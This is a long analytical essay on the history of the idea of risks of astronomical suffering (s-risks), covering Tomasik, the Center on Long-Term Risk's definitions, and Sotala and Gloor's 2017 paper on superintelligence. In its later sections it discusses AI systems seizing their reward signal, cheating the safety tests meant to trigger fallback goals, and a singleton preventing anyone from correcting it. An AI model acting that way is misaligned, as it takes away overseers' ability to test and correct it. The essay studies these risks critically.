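
Tomasik's 70 per cent figure covers only suffering, not happiness or anything else people value, so someone could accept it and still look forward to settling the galaxy. He also ignored any concessions that supporters of settlement might make.

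Tomasik considered how settlers might reduce suffering and looked for ways they might increase it at least as much. The philosopher David Pearce had written of "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Tomasik objected that nobody has found any such animals, that most alien life might be bacteria or plants, and that environmentalists would want to leave it alone. Settlers might instead spread animals from Earth, which certainly can suffer, to lifeless planets. More generally, he argued, life on a planet captures only a tiny part of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured the rest could run so many more minds that total suffering would probably rise even if it rescued every wild animal within reach.

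Tomasik's figure of 70 per cent looks rather low if suffering is all that counts. One reason he didn't go higher is that aliens might settle the same region if people didn't, and they might be less compassionate. He scored settlement guided by humane values at −0.5 and settlement by aliens at −1. He supposed that humane values had only an even chance of guiding settlement from Earth, and he scored settlement without them at −1 too, so the average for Earth is −0.75. If people stay at home, the expected score is −*P*, where *P* is the probability that aliens settle the region instead. Settlement from Earth then means less suffering only if *P* is above 75 per cent, and Tomasik thought a figure that high was hard to defend. The scores are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on what would happen in space without humanity.

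In the forum post, Tomasik wrote that he would press a button to stop post-humans from colonising the galaxy if he had to decide immediately, but he did not oppose most work to prevent human extinction. He reasoned that preventing a nuclear war makes space settlement slightly more likely but might also make the settlers more humane. He chose numbers that made the two effects cancel out. The harm was a 0.4 per cent chance that nuclear war would otherwise have ended technological progress for good, times 0.4 for the average badness of settlement. The benefit was a 16 per cent chance of avoiding a war that civilisation would have survived, times a future 5 per cent less barbaric, times a 20 per cent chance of settling space at all.

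Each product is 0.0016, but the 20 per cent also belongs in the first product, since a world that keeps its technology may still never settle space. This correction makes the benefit five times the harm. By 19 March 2013, however, Tomasik had become more worried that work against extinction was increasing suffering on balance.

### The definitions of 2016, 2017 and 2019

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea of s-risks in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* in September 2016. They credited Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term" and noted that Bostrom had written of a "hyper-existential catastrophe". They were unhappy with the older term, "existential risk". Bostrom's definition puts the end of humanity in the same class as a future full of torment, although many people would find the second far worse. In practice, people often used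 the term to mean only extinction.

The original version of their article counted an event as an s-risk if it would cause astronomical suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Daniel's *S-risks* (2017), the written version of his Boston talk, kept this comparison and specified that the suffering must be severe.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's current wording comes from the article's August 2019 revision, which redefined s-risks as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Althaus and Gloor explained that "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that people's actions can affect. The universe may contain far more suffering that nobody on Earth can affect, and even a terrible disaster might look insignificant compared with that total.

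The change replaces a fixed standard with one that depends on what the future is likely to hold. Suppose all the suffering in Earth's history comes to 1 unit, and a disaster would cause 1,000. By the older comparison, the disaster vastly exceeds everything so far. By the newer one, whether it counts depends on how much suffering people should expect that they could do something about. If that amount is 10¹⁵ units, the disaster equals a trillionth of it and hardly matters. If it is only 2,000 units, the disaster equals half of it.

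The newer definition is better for setting priorities, because it picks out the events that matter most to someone trying to reduce future suffering. But it is harder to apply. Two people who agree on what a disaster would do can still disagree about whether it is an s-risk, because they expect different futures. The definition also sets no threshold for how large a share is significant.

Copies of the older text still circulate. The summary in a bibliography entry for Althaus and Gloor (2019), *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, includes a warning about "astronomical quantities of suffering", a phrase that does not appear on the current page.

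### Overlap with existential risk

Daniel introduced s-risks with a grid that Bostrom had used to compare risks. One axis is scope, meaning how many individuals an outcome would affect. The other is severity, meaning how bad it would be for each of them. Daniel's examples fall on it roughly like this:

| Example | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal car crash | A few people | Death |
| Torture for life | One person | Worse than death |
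| Factory farming | Very many animals on Earth | Worse than never existing |
| Human extinction | Everyone alive and all future generations | Loss of everything valuable |
| S-risk | Sentient beings across much of the universe | Worse than never existing |

An s-risk is therefore about as severe as factory farming but much larger in scope. Daniel called s-risks the worst existential risks because he had defined them as having the greatest scope and severity. *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, the transcript of the talk as he gave it, presents s-risks without qualification as a subclass of existential risk.

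A case in the revised 2016 article contradicts this. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The victims would outnumber all the people who have ever lived by about a hundred trillion to one, but there would be ten billion happy beings for each victim, and civilisation would have achieved nearly everything most people could hope for. The event is an s-risk but not an x-risk, except in the weak sense that the future would have been better if the 10²⁵ had been happy too.

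In June 2019 Daniel added a similar case to the written version of his talk, in which a universe is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. That universe falls short of humanity's potential if the happiness doesn't make up for the suffering, so whether s-risks are a kind of existential risk is partly a moral question. If nothing can make up for extreme suffering, every s-risk curtails humanity's potential and is also an x-risk.

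The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, gives an example of each combination of s-risk and extinction. A misaligned AI might wipe out humanity and then simulate suffering alien civilisations, which would be both. It might only wipe out humanity. It might fill the universe with severe suffering, which would be an s-risk whether or not humanity went extinct. Or it might keep people as pets, limiting their growth without causing immense suffering, which would be neither.

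The entry adds that all s-risks are arguably also "hyperexistential", meaning that they threaten fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. The 10²⁵ victims would suffer such fates if their lives were bad enough, but many people would still prefer a future with these victims to an empty universe.

### Four arguments for concern

Althaus and Gloor argued first that astronomical suffering could come about in many ways. An AI that didn't care about suffering might create suffering workers, simulate sentient creatures for research, or cause suffering in some way nobody has thought of yet. Even if each possibility is unlikely, the chance that at least one of them happens may be fairly high. They cited a 1993 study by Bar-Hillel and Neter, who found that people underestimate such combined probabilities and even judge "A or B" less likely than A alone.

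The routes to an s-risk aren't independent, because most of them require somebody to create enormous numbers of minds that can suffer. If there were ten independent routes, each with a probability of 2 per cent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance of somebody creating these minds, and that each route then has a 10 per cent chance. Each route still has an overall probability of 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one falls to about 13 per cent, and adding more such routes can't raise it above 20 per cent.

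Baumann (2017) made the same argument in an introduction to s-risks that he has since revised. He listed three assumptions behind it: technology will advance far enough to make space settlement feasible, it will make vast suffering easier to create, and the powerful will care too little about the weak. He found all three plausible, but the argument requires all of them to be true. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. That is far from negligible, and would justify some concern if anyone could defend the individual figures.

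Althaus and Gloor directed their second argument at optimists. Some prominent effective altruists had privately told them that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering in the future. Althaus and Gloor thought that such an extreme ratio would need an enormous amount of evidence, given how little anyone knows about the far future. Even a small doubt lowers the ratio drastically. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of a million to one, but allows a 1 per cent chance that the future will contain as much suffering as happiness. If both futures contain the same total amount of experience, expected happiness is only about 200 times expected suffering.

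Many people would still consider 200 to 1 a wonderful prospect. Althaus and Gloor thought that expected happiness would exceed expected suffering, plausibly by quite a lot, if one weighs extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally. They were less sure that the median future would be good, since most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain a huge amount of it. A person's priorities should depend on how much happiness they think it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. At 200 to 1, someone who requires 100 units should want humanity to survive, and someone who requires 1,000 should not, unless survival also makes the future better.

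They also suggested reasons why people might be too hopeful. People tend to overestimate the probability of good events and to believe what they would like to be true. Thinking about vast suffering is depressing, whereas working towards utopia is inspiring, and preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families. These are reasonable guesses about why people neglect s-risks, but they are much weaker as evidence that the future will be bad, because people can have a motive for optimism and still be right.

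Third, Althaus and Gloor argued that avoiding very bad futures might be easier than reaching a very good one. Creating vast happiness without vast suffering requires getting many things right, which they compared to hitting a bull's-eye, while avoiding the worst futures only requires missing certain parts of the target.

This is hard to reconcile with their first argument. If an s-risk can arise in many unrelated ways, someone who wants to prevent it has to block all of them, which also means getting many things right. The two arguments are consistent only if some measures work against many of these routes at once. Daniel's toy example was an AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years, which nobody knew how to build. The shutdown would hardly help against extinction, but it would end any suffering the AI was causing, whatever the reason.

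The last argument was that s-risks were neglected. In 2017 Daniel knew of no other organisation in effective altruism that explicitly focused on them, though he thought that some work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also reduced them. He inferred that there might be easy opportunities left, an inference also made in the 2016 article. This is plausible but weak, since a field can also be empty because nobody can find anything useful to do in it. Daniel told his audience that FRI had found no "silver bullet".

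### Daniel on priorities and Pascal's wager

Daniel warned his audience not to conclude that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do just because s-risks are the worst risks. He agreed that they are the worst risks, which was true by his definition, but he rejected the premise that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks. Scope and severity measure only how bad an outcome would be. The value of working on it also depends on how likely it is, how much anyone can do about it, and how many people are already trying. If s-risks had a probability of zero, or nobody could affect them, working on them would make no sense. He allowed that some people's values might give them an extra reason to focus on the worst outcomes, but even they would need some chance of success.

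He therefore had to argue that s-risks were reasonably likely. He warned against dismissing them because they sound absurd, since people judge probability partly by how easily they can recall an example, and unprecedented events have no examples to recall. He then pointed to two technologies that many people already took seriously, artificial sentience and superintelligent AI. He said that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, and that researchers had drawn up a roadmap for copying a human brain in software.

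Daniel concluded that s-risks were "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, and that anyone who worried about extinction but not s-risks had the burden of proof. In a journal paper the same year, Sotala and Gloor (2017) also called the two comparably likely. Both claims are hard to check. A misaligned AI that causes vast suffering must also create minds that suffer, so this kind of s-risk has to be less likely than misalignment. S-risks under human control would raise the total, but nobody has measured by how much. Daniel offered no figure, and it is hard to see why the burden of proof should fall only on those who doubt the extra steps.

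Daniel was especially keen to answer the comparison with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should obey God's commands, however unlikely they think God's existence is, because the stakes are so high. Daniel replied that Pascal had relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, and had no grounds for thinking its hell more likely than a rival one. Worries about s-risks, he said, draw instead on scientific theories and knowledge of history. Baumann added that people often reject an argument as Pascalian when the probabilities in it aren't tiny.

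Daniel's reply shows that one can reason about s-risks by weighing evidence in the ordinary way. It does not show that their probability is substantial, and he claimed only that such reasoning "could in principle" justify that conclusion. Even if an s-risk is fairly likely, the chance that one person's work will prevent it is minute. In 2014, for example, Tomasik estimated that a year's work would prevent less than a billionth of a billionth of future suffering. One person's vote also has very little chance of changing the outcome, as does most political campaigning. Few people reject either as Pascalian, though neither has such enormous stakes.

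### How much of this concerned conflict

The 2016 article contains very little about conflict. In one sentence, Althaus and Gloor mention that a ruthless faction competing with a compassionate one might extort concessions by threatening to bring about things the other side abhors. In a footnote, they warn that rebuilding after a disaster might lead to worse arms races, and in the closing lines they describe how things may slide towards the abyss "when actors only follow their own incentives". Nearly everything else they write about the causes of suffering concerns an AI or an economy that is indifferent to it.

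Daniel discussed conflict at greater length in 2017. He began with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man named Matt tries to make Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, work as a household assistant. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt only wants her to obey and doesn't value her pain. Daniel said the story showed how someone without evil intent could cause severe suffering, but that it was not an s-risk because the scale was too small.

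He then named three routes to an s-risk: evil intent, accident and conflict. He thought evil intent was the least plausible. People might cause suffering by accident if the first sentient programs could not communicate that they were suffering, or if an AI built to make paperclips ran sentient simulations to improve production. In a conflict, agents competing for the same resources may leave everyone worse off and cause suffering that none of them wants. As evidence, he pointed to ordinary wars, which governments rarely wage for the sake of the bloodshed.

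This explains why rivals might cause suffering, but not how the suffering would reach a cosmic scale. After the talk, someone asked for s-risks that didn't involve AI or copied brains, and Daniel described a messy future in which many factions control AI. He expected harm similar to factory farming in that future, because factions would pursue economic goals without caring enough about the consequences. He did not mention threats or wars between them.

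In the talk, he suggested that AI policy could reduce s-risks by making a multipolar world less likely. The written version has only a more general remark about strengthening international cooperation. Fewer rival powers would mean fewer parties to fight, but Tomasik's compromise essays suggest a drawback, because if one power controls everything, nobody can bargain with it on behalf of those it ignores.

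### Objections and replies

Several of the accidents that might create suffering might equally create happiness. If an AI can run programs that happen to suffer, it can also run happy ones, and the happiness might offset the suffering. Althaus and Gloor conceded this in a footnote and gave two replies. First, anyone who cares even somewhat more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness will still see a net loss. Second, they argued that far fewer arrangements of matter contain something people would value highly than contain something terrible, so accidents are more likely to produce something terrible.

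They illustrated the second reply with a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance from random motions of particles and then vanishes. Many people would not care much whether such a brain had a few seconds of bliss, since the bliss would belong to no actual life, but they would care if it were in agony. This probably describes most people's values, but someone who thinks that pleasure is good wherever it occurs, and as good as equally intense pain is bad, has no reason to accept either reply.

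Much of the case for prioritizing s-risks depends on values. Nearly everyone agrees that preventing vast suffering would be good, but people who also want vast happiness may think it more important that humanity survives. Althaus and Gloor answered them partly by appealing to moral uncertainty. If a person gives each moral view she finds plausible some seats in an imaginary parliament, views that stress suffering will get a share of her resources. This argument supports spending something on s-risks, perhaps a good deal, but not putting them first.

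Others dispute the prediction that survival would make things worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that if humanity died out, another species or an alien civilisation might take its place, which makes human survival more valuable. Tomasik had considered the argument about aliens and found it persuasive only if they were very likely to come. A related argument is that if people survive, they can decide later whether to spread into space. Tomasik replied that this assumes they will decide well. He expected most people who discovered a huge new source of computing power to use it to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly. Althaus and Gloor were more willing to accept the argument, and thought that even people who care strongly about suffering should welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open.

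Simon Knutsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, approached the question without weighing total happiness against total suffering. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* (Knutsson, 2025), he asked when it is acceptable to expose others to risk. He thought it especially wrong if the possible harm is great, the victims haven't consented, someone else would benefit, and the benefit is "pure", meaning that it relieves nothing bad. For example, a driver might be justified in slightly endangering pedestrians to rush an injured person to hospital, but the same driving would be much harder to excuse if it were done to intensify someone's pleasure.

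Knutsson argued that settling space to create more happy lives has all these faults. The people who would suffer in a terrible future are probably not the ones who would have flourished in a good one, so nobody takes the gamble on their own behalf. He concluded that people should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that do not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. Reducing s-risks mostly avoids the charge of reckless gambling because it doesn't require anyone to create new beings. He expected the main objection to be that the effort should go to something more important. He thought some critics would prefer to help people who are suffering now, but he did not accept this as a reason to avoid a strong focus on s-risks.

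Knutsson's analysis is useful to those who distrust calculations with 10³⁵ lives, but it can also be turned against having children. Parents expose a child to a risk of terrible suffering without its consent, and on his account a happy existence is a candidate for a pure benefit. Most people don't think this makes having children wrong. Knutsson also doubts that positive value exists at all. He insists that his analysis doesn't simply apply that view, but readers who think a happy life is a real good for the person who lives it will be less troubled by the gamble.

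### How writers use the term now

Both definitions remain in use. The Center on Long-Term Risk has kept its 2019 wording, while Baumann's 2022 book, which Knutsson quotes, still compares s-risks with all the suffering on Earth so far. Writers at both groups also sort s-risks by cause. Baumann distinguishes incidental s-risks, in which an efficient solution to some problem happens to involve suffering, from agential ones, in which an agent actively wants to cause harm. DiGiovanni adds natural s-risks, which arise without any agent's involvement. Daniel's three routes fit into this scheme as follows:

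| Cause in Daniel's talk | Current class | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Incidental | An AI runs sentient simulations for research |
| Evil intent | Agential | A sadistic dictator controls advanced technology |
| Conflict | Agential | One side carries out a threat against another |
| None | Natural | Animals suffer on planets that nobody has visited |

The agential class combines two causes that Daniel had kept separate. A sadist wants suffering for its own sake, while someone who carries out a threat may dislike the suffering and only want their future threats to be believed. The difference matters for prevention because keeping cruel people out of power doesn't stop ordinary people from threatening each other.

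Researchers also look for risk factors, conditions that make an s-risk more likely or more severe. Knutsson lists advanced technology, large-scale space settlement, malevolent leaders, conflict and a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, and adds the ability to create vast numbers of new beings. He calls conflict perhaps the most prominent, especially an escalating war between global powers with powerful technology. One of his proposals is to help victims of current wars of aggression defend themselves, which would relieve suffering now and might make such wars less rewarding in the future.

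## The 2017 paper on superintelligence as cause and cure

Sotala and Gloor published FRI's most detailed account of AI and s-risks in the journal *Informatica* in December 2017, six months after Daniel's talk. They argued that a badly designed superintelligence could cause astronomical suffering, and that a well-designed one might be the best hope of preventing it. Their account of the causes reprints some material from Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), an FRI report that also proposed ways to make failures less terrible.

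### Three types of outcome

In a deliberately simple calculation, Sotala and Gloor gave a mostly happy life a value of +1, a mostly unhappy life −1 and never existing 0. They then distinguished three outcomes, and a single future can belong to more than one type:

| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, part of the population suffers so badly that the total dwarfs all the suffering in Earth's history | One galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people |
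| Net suffering | At some time, mostly unhappy people outnumber mostly happy ones | 60 billion unhappy people and 40 billion happy ones, a total of −20 billion |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Over all time, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones | Every later generation also has 60 billion unhappy people and 40 billion happy ones |

The example with galaxies comes from the Future of Life Institute's interview with Sotala, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018). In the second example, if the next generation had 10 billion unhappy people and 90 billion happy ones, the total for both generations would rise to +60 billion.

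The last two definitions count people but don't measure how intensely they feel. A village of 51 slightly unhappy people and 49 ecstatic ones would meet the definition of net suffering, although few people would call it an s-risk. Sotala suggested in the interview that factory farming might already make humanity's overall balance negative, though he called the point controversial.

Sotala and Gloor expected classical utilitarians to accept astronomical suffering, or a period of net suffering, if even more happiness could not be achieved without it, but never to accept pan-generational net suffering. That last claim depends on counting every life as +1 or −1. A utilitarian who also measured the intensity of happiness and suffering might accept a mildly unhappy majority for the sake of a blissful minority.

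People who give absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering, or who accept the Asymmetry between creating happy and miserable lives, would reject even the future with 500 happy galaxies. Epicureans and many Buddhists would also reject it, because they regard happiness as the absence of suffering and so see no reason to create happy beings. Prioritarians, who think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, might accept or reject it, depending on how much more they think it matters. If people have a right to escape unnecessary suffering, the happiness of others may not make up for violating that right.

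These disagreements matter most when someone has to choose between risks. Sotala described someone who faces another extinction threat and switches on an untested AGI, thinking that everyone will die anyway. This could be a terrible decision if the AGI might cause vast suffering. He doubted that anyone would settle the underlying ethical disagreement, and he and Gloor recommended looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other.

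Sotala and Gloor were less careful about maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom had rejected the rule because extinction is always possible, so following it would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow. Sotala and Gloor replied that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so following maximin would mean trying to prevent those, which might not differ much from Bostrom's advice to avoid existential catastrophes. But maximin implies choosing extinction if survival carries any risk of an outcome worse than extinction and extinction would rule that outcome out.

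### Where competition could lead

If nobody controls the world, competition may lead to outcomes that nobody wants. This argument is the article's closest to the later idea of structural risk. Bostrom had once assumed that a civilisation able to settle space would also be able to make its members' lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor replied that people don't always use such abilities. In 2017 about 795 million people went hungry while a third of all food was wasted. Better ships made it possible to carry nearly 12 million Africans into slavery.

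The paper's main example comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which imagines an economy where most minds are uploads, or software copies of human brains, that work constantly. Nobody knows whether happy uploads would be the most productive. If anxious or miserable ones did better, employers would have a reason to run those instead. Bostrom compared such a life to that of a runner on a steep treadmill who wishes they had not been born and has 49 years to go until the next break, which will also be their death.

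Even a small advantage would be enough for one kind of upload to displace nearly all of the other. Suppose that half the firms run contented uploads and half run anxious ones, and that the firms with anxious uploads grow 5 per cent faster each year. After a century those firms will be about 130 times as large as the others, and fewer than 1 per cent of uploads will be contented. This can happen without any owner wanting it, and an owner who refuses to go along with it loses customers. But if contented uploads gave their firms the advantage, the same process would almost eliminate misery. The danger therefore depends on which kind of mind works better, and Bostrom claimed only that nobody can be sure.

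Sotala and Gloor took the general form of the problem from the blogger Scott Alexander. In 2014 he collected cases, such as arms races and overused common land, in which people must sacrifice something they value or lose to competitors who will. He also noted that nearly everyone would benefit if all countries halved their armed forces and spent the savings on infrastructure, but nobody has an incentive to bring this about. Sotala and Gloor concluded that badly aligned incentives might still produce a particular kind of suffering even if everyone wanted to prevent it.

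They then argued that undirected change tends to be bad. Competition and evolution push civilisation in directions that are "effectively random" with respect to what people value. Good outcomes usually need many things to go right at once, which they called the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. If a good society needs ten independent conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 35 per cent. Bad events also affect people more than good ones do. On average, people never fully recover from divorce, widowhood or disability, whereas the pleasure of a marriage or a new job fades almost completely.

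This argument has several gaps. Competition favours whatever is productive rather than selecting at random, and happier minds may be more or less productive. The Anna Karenina principle explains why a society might fail to be good, but a failed society could be empty or dull instead of full of pain. The findings about divorce and marriage concern human psychology, which uploads would inherit but newly designed minds might not. Sotala and Gloor said their considerations suggested, but did not guarantee, that unguided development would eventually cause massive suffering. The argument supports the weaker conclusion that nobody should expect competition to protect well-being.

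They also mentioned evidence that people cope with bad conditions better than outsiders expect. In one study, people in the slums of Calcutta reported being satisfied with many parts of their lives. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery. But the study mostly measured how people judged their lives, which may differ from how they felt day to day.

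### Three optimistic replies

The economist Robin Hanson, who had studied the idea of an upload economy at length, predicted in a 2016 book that uploads would spend most of their time working but would generally be happy. Sotala and Gloor objected that he was relying on a lucky coincidence between economic pressure and well-being. Their objection is fair, but they gave no reason to expect that economic pressure would work against well-being instead.

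Hanson later answered Alexander directly in *Earth a status report*. He argued that animals with brains have competed for at least half a billion years and that their lives seem to have been worth living on average, so competition has plainly not destroyed everything of value. The claim about averages is the weak point, because Tomasik and many others think that most wild animals live badly. Past competition also acted on bodies and brains that changed slowly, whereas a firm could edit an upload and copy it a million times in an afternoon.

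Ben West, a writer in the effective altruism movement, argued in 2017 that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they would stop if meat grown from cells became cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for slaves. If the most efficient methods tend not to involve suffering, progress should eliminate much of it.

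West's examples show that efficiency can reduce suffering, but machines replaced slaves because they were stronger and cheaper to run, not because they were incapable of suffering. Software that suffers may be just as fast as software that doesn't. The argument is weakest where customers want a mind. West accepted that game worlds might contain sentient characters, and Sotala and Gloor noted that players of today's games often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If ten million players each had a thousand sentient opponents, there would be 10 billion victims, more than the human population.

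In a 2012 counterargument, Carl Shulman supposed that advanced civilisations might devote some of their resources to hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. He called such matter hedonium, according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, and its painful counterpart dolorium. If the two are equally efficient and people are even slightly kinder than they are cruel, the pleasure could outweigh everything else.

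For example, a civilisation might have a million computers. A thousand run hedonium, producing 10,000 units of pleasure each, and a hundred run dolorium, producing 10,000 units of pain each. The rest run ordinary minds that are slightly unhappy, at −1 each. The total is about +8 million, although only one computer in a thousand produces any pleasure and the civilisation contains about 2 million units of pain. Shulman's argument is therefore a reason to think that net suffering is less likely, but not that astronomical suffering is. Sotala and Gloor added that someone might create dolorium to extort concessions from those who care about suffering.

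Knutsson (2017) doubted that comparing the efficiency of producing pleasure and pain is meaningful. He wrote that asking whether a joule produces more pleasure or more pain is like asking whether it produces more fear or more pride, since nobody has defined the units. One proposed unit is the smallest noticeable difference in feeling, but a machine built to produce as many such differences as possible might not suffer very much. Even if the finished machines were equally efficient, those that produce pain might be easier to build. Shulman's conclusion depends on a way of adding up pleasure and pain that philosophers have not agreed on, though these objections don't show that he was wrong.

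Shulman's argument is also weaker in a world with a single ruler, or singleton. Sotala and Gloor pointed out that a singleton without compassion could prevent anyone from creating hedonium, whereas in a divided world at least some factions might create it.

### How a superintelligence could cause suffering

A superintelligence would probably build many smaller systems to do its work, such as robots or programs that act as scientists. If these can suffer, they are what Tomasik called suffering subroutines. Pain evolved in a wide variety of animals, which suggests that it is a simple way to control behaviour. An AI with no concern for suffering would use pain wherever it helped even slightly.

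Sotala and Gloor cited Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them suffered, that star would have 10¹⁶ victims, roughly 100,000 times the number of humans who have ever lived.

They also suggested why such workers might feel little pleasure to balance the pain. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions trigger specific reactions, such as flight, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that planned everything centrally might need the quick reactions but have little use for workers who developed themselves.

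Evolution had to work with animal brains, but an engineer might find a painless signal that did the same job as pain. Gloor himself wrote in 2016 that it was unclear whether workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered. People with a condition called pain asymbolia recognise pain but don't mind it, and Sotala took this as a sign that minds could have the warning without the suffering. Tomasik was less hopeful. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, he said he was very confused about whether minds could run on degrees of pleasure alone, and doubted that future robots would choose such a design out of altruism.

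Even an AI that disliked suffering might cause it. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If designing painless robots took a day, about 9 × 10¹⁸ potential lives would be lost. A classical utilitarian AI that accepted this estimate would launch robots that suffered rather than wait, unless it expected them to live at least that many miserable lives. Gloor thought such an AI might be able to prevent most of this suffering while giving up no more than 15 per cent of the happiness it could create. It would be more likely to do so if it took other moral views into account, as Tomasik's essays on compromise recommended.

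A second route is what Bostrom called mind crime. To learn about human psychology, an AI might simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, test how they react and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life many times to estimate how common aliens are, repeating the suffering of wild animals each time.

The third route is flawed realization, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but makes a disastrous mistake. It might give too much weight to values that people held in the past. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the risk of "improper" dreams mattered more than the pain. Gloor had called flawed realizations near misses. His worst example was an AI that fills the universe with human-like beings in conditions that its programmers thought would be good, but that turn out to be miserable.

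Sotala and Gloor also recommended general work on aligning AI with human values, since most people don't want vast suffering. But such work could increase expected suffering if it made near misses more likely. In an invented example, an AI with alien goals would cause 10 units of suffering, a near miss 1,000 and a fully aligned AI none. Before any safety research, the chances of these outcomes are 80, 5 and 15 per cent, so the expected suffering is 58 units. If the research changes the chances to 55, 10 and 35 per cent, success becomes more than twice as likely, but expected suffering rises to 105.5 units. Other figures could reverse the result, so someone who cares mainly about suffering needs to know how safety research affects the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of success.

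### Fail-safe measures and fallback goals

Gloor's report responded to this problem by proposing "fail-safe" measures, meaning those that would reduce the suffering an AI causes once control has failed. He credited Tomasik with the central idea and explained that FRI had come to it late because it had spent too long asking whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's version has nearly the same text, but its subtitle is only "In favor of" such measures, whereas the original called them possibly "our top intervention".

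Gloor thought fail-safe measures would be easier than full alignment. This was an early form of the bull's-eye argument he made with Althaus that September. A utopia requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, choose good values, find a way to program them and avoid many technical mistakes that are hard to foresee. If each of these four steps had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of a utopia would be about 6 per cent. Fail-safe measures also have broader appeal, since hardly anyone objects to making a failure less painful.

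Some of his proposals concerned which safety problems to solve first. When choosing how to give an AI values, researchers could favour methods that do little harm if they go wrong, or they could concentrate on the type of AI whose failures would be worst. Other proposals, which he called "graceful fails", would change what a failed AI does. Early experiments could use dummy goals, which are easy to program, interesting enough for measuring progress and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly becomes superintelligent.

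His best-known proposal was a backup goal, which the 2017 article renamed a fallback goal. The AI would start with an ambitious goal, such as carrying out human values. If that goal failed safety tests, the AI would switch to a simpler one that was less likely to turn out badly. Sotala and Gloor kept this idea but not the dummy goals, and added that an AI might instead buy time for people to solve alignment properly.

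Choosing the simpler goal is difficult because modest goals can also be dangerous, as Gloor's own report explains. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has few resources to spare for anything else, so it may run few simulations. One that only wants to protect a single paperclip can use a galaxy's resources to guard it, including by studying and simulating possible enemies. Gloor had the same worry about AI systems that learn from rewards, which might seize control of their reward signal and then devote everything to protecting it. A safe fallback would therefore have to limit how much the AI does, however modest its goal. Reducing suffering is not a safe fallback goal either if there are several superintelligences, because others could try to control the AI by threatening to create suffering.

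The tests that trigger the switch raise further problems. If 100 of 1,000 AI systems had dangerous goals, a test that caught 90 of them but also wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the good ones would prevent 90 disasters and lose 45 utopias. Someone who cares mostly about suffering would accept that trade, but someone who cares mostly about utopia might want a less sensitive test, a disagreement Gloor foresaw. A test for suffering would also need a theory of which programs suffer, and an AI that preferred its original goal would have a reason to cheat. Fallback goals are easier than full alignment only if a crude test is good enough and the AI can't evade it.

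As a different safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed not giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that a small error could not make it pursue their opposite.

A follow-up, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, gave Gloor's approach a new name but described the case for it as mostly theoretical so far, which it still is. Gloor imagined programmers writing a goal in layers, whereas developers of today's leading models train large neural networks on text and then on rewards. Nobody can identify the part of such a network that contains its goal, so there is no obvious place to attach a second one. No leading company is publicly known to have built the kind of fallback goal Gloor described.

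The concern behind the proposal has lasted better, and some of its advocates have turned to governance. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a recent paper announcement on the EA Forum, warns that aligning AI with society's current values could lock in their flaws. This resembles Sotala and Gloor's flawed realization, except that the AI would copy people's real values correctly. Another recent post, *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, argues that the field has given suffering comparatively little attention.

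### A cure that could become the cause

Sotala and Gloor thought a superintelligence that became a singleton could prevent almost any outcome. They did not expect a world government or a gradual convergence of everyone's values to do this soon. But Bostrom had defined a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, including threats from within. If its goals were wrong, it could use the same powers that stop a race to the bottom to prevent anyone from correcting it.

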